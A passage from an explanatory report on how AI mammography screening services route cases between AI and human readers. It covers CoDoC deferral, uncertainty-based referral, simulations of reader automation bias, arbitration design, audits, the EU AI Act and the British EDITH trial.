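Leibig's thresholds depend mainly on how well the AI performs. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, also accounted for how well clinicians perform at each level of the AI's score. Their program, CoDoC, came from Google and was published in a journal in 2023. It learns from the AI's score, the clinician's decision and whether the woman had cancer for each past examination, without using the images.

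Take a score at which the AI would say "normal". Handing such examinations to a clinician gains the cancers that the clinician would catch and costs the false alarms that the clinician would raise:

value of deferring = λ × (share of all cancers that have this score and that clinicians flag) − (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy women who have this score and whom clinicians flag)

λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a point of sensitivity is worth compared with a point of specificity. CoDoC defers to the clinician if the value of deferring is positive. At scores the AI would classify as cancer, deferring spares the healthy women whom clinicians would clear but misses the cancers that clinicians would miss.

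In an invented example, clinicians flag 12 of every 1,000 cancers and 150 of every 100,000 healthy women within a certain band of low scores. With λ at 0.5, the value of deferring is 0.006 − 0.00075, which is positive, so a clinician reads these examinations. With λ at 0.1, it is 0.0012 − 0.00135, which is negative, so the AI clears them. What happens to Hannah could depend on the choice of λ, which is a judgement about how to weigh missed cancers against false alarms and cannot be derived from data.

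Few cancers fall at each score, so the raw shares vary erratically from one score to the next. CoDoC smooths them by spreading each past case over neighbouring scores. Smoothing makes little difference with large collections of past cases, but it made the routing more reliable on a small American dataset.

On mammograms from 25,856 British women, double reading had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. CoDoC, which deferred to double reading when it predicted that would be better, reached 68.3% and 96.9%, and human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per examination. The paper's headline figure is a 25% reduction in false positives, but the two specificities imply a reduction of about 20%.

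CoDoC doesn't always help. The researchers also tested it on chest X-rays with five commercial programs for detecting tuberculosis. For the two best programs, deferring to radiologists brought no improvement, even when the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases. Deferring helps only if radiologists do better than the AI within some range of its scores. The gain could therefore shrink as programs improve, unless radiologists keep an advantage on some kinds of cancer.

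Dvijotham and colleagues assumed that clinicians read without AI help, and they took the clinicians' decisions from old records. In a working service, readers would know that the AI hadn't settled any examination that reached them. Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical settings hypothetical. CoDoC also chooses whose opinion to use beforehand, instead of resolving a disagreement that has arisen, so if it lets the AI clear Hannah, nobody learns whether a reader would have objected.

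### Asking the AI how uncertain it is

Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands tested a third approach in *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident*, published in 2025. They used 41,469 Dutch screening examinations from 15,522 women, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. The AI estimates the probability of malignancy and how uncertain that estimate is. According to Healthcare in Europe, if the uncertainty is low, the woman is cleared when the estimate is low and recalled when it is high, and two radiologists read all the other examinations.

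The best measure of uncertainty was the *entropy* of the average probability for the most suspicious region. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p*, entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy is highest, at 1, when *p* is 0.5, and falls towards 0 as *p* approaches 0 or 1. Regions with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.98 both have an entropy of 0.14. A limit on entropy is therefore equivalent to two thresholds on the average probability, equally far from 0.5. The method closely resembles decision referral, with the large difference that no radiologist has to approve a confident recall.

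In the simulation, radiologists read 61.9% of the examinations. The system found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000, about the same as double reading. The researchers also suggested a more cautious version, quoted by AJMC, in which the AI acts alone only on confident low estimates and radiologists read the rest. A human would then again have to agree with Alice's flag. Verboom told RSNA that services are "not there yet" on sending women home without a radiologist reading their examinations, and that doing so would require quality control.

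All three methods can identify examinations on which the AI is uncertain, but an AI that has missed a cancer entirely may be just as confident as it is about a healthy breast. If Hannah's score is low enough, all three will let the AI clear her. Under decision referral, a radiologist could still check the images behind the prefilled report, but automation bias would discourage this.

### Adding human behaviour to the model

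Researchers in the Australian state of Victoria included readers' reactions in a simulation published in 2024. They used 149,105 past screening episodes and first calculated how each pathway would perform if the AI had no influence on the people:

| Pathway | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers with arbitration | 79.8% | 96.0% | – |
| AI replaces one reader | 82.3% | 96.3% | 48% fewer |
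| AI decides alone on the highest and lowest scores | 81.7% | 96.6% | 81% fewer |
| Triage, with 90% going to one reader | 77.2% | 95.7% | 46% fewer |

Readers then saw the AI's verdict and changed their minds in a given share of disagreements, the *s* in the earlier formula for accuracy with AI. In a neutral version, readers switched to the AI's verdict regardless of whether it was right. In a positive version, they switched only when it was right, and in a negative version only when it was wrong.

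Triage depended most on these assumptions, because every reader saw the AI's result. If readers corrected half of their decisions in the positive version, sensitivity was 3.4 points higher than with ordinary double reading, whereas in the negative version it was 6.7 points lower. Readers had to accept about 15% of the AI's useful corrections to match double reading. MASAI's readers found more cancers despite doing fewer readings, which suggests that in practice the AI helped them more than it misled them.

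Replacing a reader with AI looked much safer, because only the arbitrator saw the AI's result. In the neutral or negative version, sensitivity fell below that of double reading only when arbitrators deferred to the AI in more than about 30% of disagreements.

The simulation also shows that automation bias can be useful. The AI had a sensitivity of 75.0%, compared with 66.3% for the average reader, and slightly better specificity. A lone reader who always deferred to the AI would therefore improve. But an arbitrator who did the same would miss more cancers, because the simulated arbitrators already recognised 97.5% of the cancers that reached them.

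The 97.5% figure is the weakest part of the model. It came from real arbitrators who were settling disagreements between two human readers, but the simulation applied it to women whom only the AI had flagged. Warren and colleagues' arbitrators in London dismissed most of the interval cancers that the AI had flagged. Replacing a reader with AI found only 33 extra cancers in the whole Australian dataset, and arbitrators like those in London could easily have eliminated that advantage.

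The model also treats all disagreements alike, but real readers are more likely to defer to the AI when its score is 95 than when it is just over the threshold, and when the finding is a faint shadow rather than an obvious mass. It does not account for how removing low-risk examinations affects the people who read the rest. Its ranking of the pathways is a reason to test them, but its percentages are too unreliable to use in planning a service.

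### Designing the arbitration

A service that chooses one of these designs still has to decide what to tell arbitrators. In Stockholm, they could see when only the AI had flagged a case, and the investigators suspected that this made them more likely to dismiss the flag. One remedy would be to show the marked area without saying whether a radiologist or the AI marked it.

In the French experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, hiding from second readers whether a flag came from AI or a radiologist brought no clear benefit, and nobody appears to have tested this on a consensus panel. It would also deprive the panel of evidence, because the chance of cancer differs between AI flags and radiologists' flags. Telling arbitrators how often each kind of flag has turned out to be cancer in their own service would correct prejudice without hiding the source, but this is only a suggestion.

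Another choice is whether ordinary readers can stop a case from reaching arbitration. In one arm of EDITH, the large British trial that began recruiting in November 2026, a very high AI score sends the examination to arbitration even if the readers see nothing. Under this rule, two readers could not dismiss Alice's flag without arbitration. The trial will test the whole pathway, so its results may not show how much this rule contributed.

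Who sits on the panel may also matter, since nobody there represents the AI's side. A service could exclude the original readers from cases that only the AI flagged, or ask one member to argue for the flag. Published studies do not appear to have tested either idea in breast screening.

### First opinions, training and audits

Researchers have run experiments on recording the reader's first opinion, and the German safety net included this step in routine practice. Its effect on accuracy is mixed, but the record is useful because without it a service can't tell whether Hannah's reader saw the distortion and dismissed it or never saw it.

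Training readers on known AI failures has much less evidence behind it. In experiments, general warnings have had mixed results among students and no clear benefit among radiologists. Showing readers cancers that their own program missed, along with its usual false alarms, is a more specific approach that still needs a trial. Leibig and colleagues argue that AI providers should have to offer careful education and monitor how readers respond, to avoid repeating the history of CAD.

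The trials show that logging disagreements is already practical. To be useful for an audit, a log needs the software version, the threshold, the score, the position of each mark, the reader's decision before and after seeing the marks, and eventually the woman's outcome. Without outcomes, a log can show that readers overrule the AI more often than they did last year, but not whether they are right to do so.

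Even with a complete log, omission errors take a long time to detect. Among German women whose examinations the AI tagged as normal, radiologists working without the AI viewer found 23 cancers per 100,000. A service that sent a random sample of such examinations to ordinary double reading would have to check more than 4,000 to expect to find one cancer, so these checks make sense only if many services pool their results.

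Software updates raise the same difficulty. A change in how often the AI flags women can be detected quickly. If it normally flags 7% of them, a rise to 11% would stand out after 1,000 examinations, and a drift of about this size was caught at the London installation in 2023–24 before anyone acted on the output. A loss of sensitivity is harder to detect, because a service that screens 20,000 women a year finds perhaps 35 cancers in three months, too few to distinguish an AI that flags 85% of them from one that flags 75%.

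Testing each new version on stored mammograms of past cancers, including interval cancers, before it goes live would give an answer much sooner. This too is more a proposal than a tested safeguard. A related step, retuning the deferral rule on local cases, has been tested retrospectively. When Dvijotham and colleagues moved their AI to an American hospital whose data it had not been trained on, its accuracy fell, but retuning restored an advantage over both the AI alone and the radiologists. They report an improvement with as few as 40 local cases. The retuning changed which cases were deferred to radiologists but did not correct the AI's own errors.

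### Current rules and the EDITH trial

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to disregard or override the output, and to stay aware of a possible tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. The article doesn't require a person to look at every image, so it does not plainly forbid an AI from clearing low-risk mammograms. But it is doubtful that approving a prefilled report without looking counts as effective oversight.

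Screening guidance is stricter, since the European and English documents described earlier both keep two human readers. The EDITH trial will test departures from that standard. In *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, Zhang (2026) reports for China's Xinhua news agency that the trial started in Cambridgeshire and that the NHS will change its pathway only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as current practice. According to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026), the trial will invite nearly 700,000 women.

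The trial's entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets out three arms. About 30 centres will run all three, assigning whole clinic days at random:

| Arm | First step | Who reads | What happens on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Human reading | Two experts | Human arbitration |
| AI replaces the second reader | Human reading | One expert, then the AI | Human arbitration |
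| Triage | AI score, which the experts can see | One expert if low, two if high | Human arbitration, which is automatic for very high scores |

Each centre in the trial will use one AI program, chosen at random. If the program can't read a mammogram, for instance because the woman has breast implants, two experts will read it as usual. The University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women that the AI has proved as accurate as a human at finding cancer. That claim describes the program alone, whereas the trial will show how each combination of program and people performs.

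Hannah faces the risk already described in the triage arm, because a single expert will read her mammogram and see her low score. EDITH's researchers plan to study readers' behaviour, including how it varies with experience, the length of a reading session and the AI's threshold. They also plan to compare the competing programs on mammograms from the trial. If they include the control arm's images, they could compare how many cancers readers found among low-scoring women when they saw the AI's score and when they didn't. PRAIM allowed only a crude version of that comparison.

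The first analysis will cover cancers found and women recalled. The trial's ISRCTN entry lists one extra cancer found per 1,000 women as a worthwhile difference, and up to two extra recalls per 1,000 as acceptable. Even a successful result may not solve the staffing problem that makes AI attractive. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

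Results on interval cancers will come after more than three years of follow-up or a second round of screening. At the rate in Warren and colleagues' London study, about three per 1,000 women, each arm would have roughly 650 interval cancers. A difference of more than about 11% between two arms would then be hard to attribute to chance, although assigning whole clinic days might raise that threshold slightly. MASAI could not rule out an increase in interval cancers of up to 18%.
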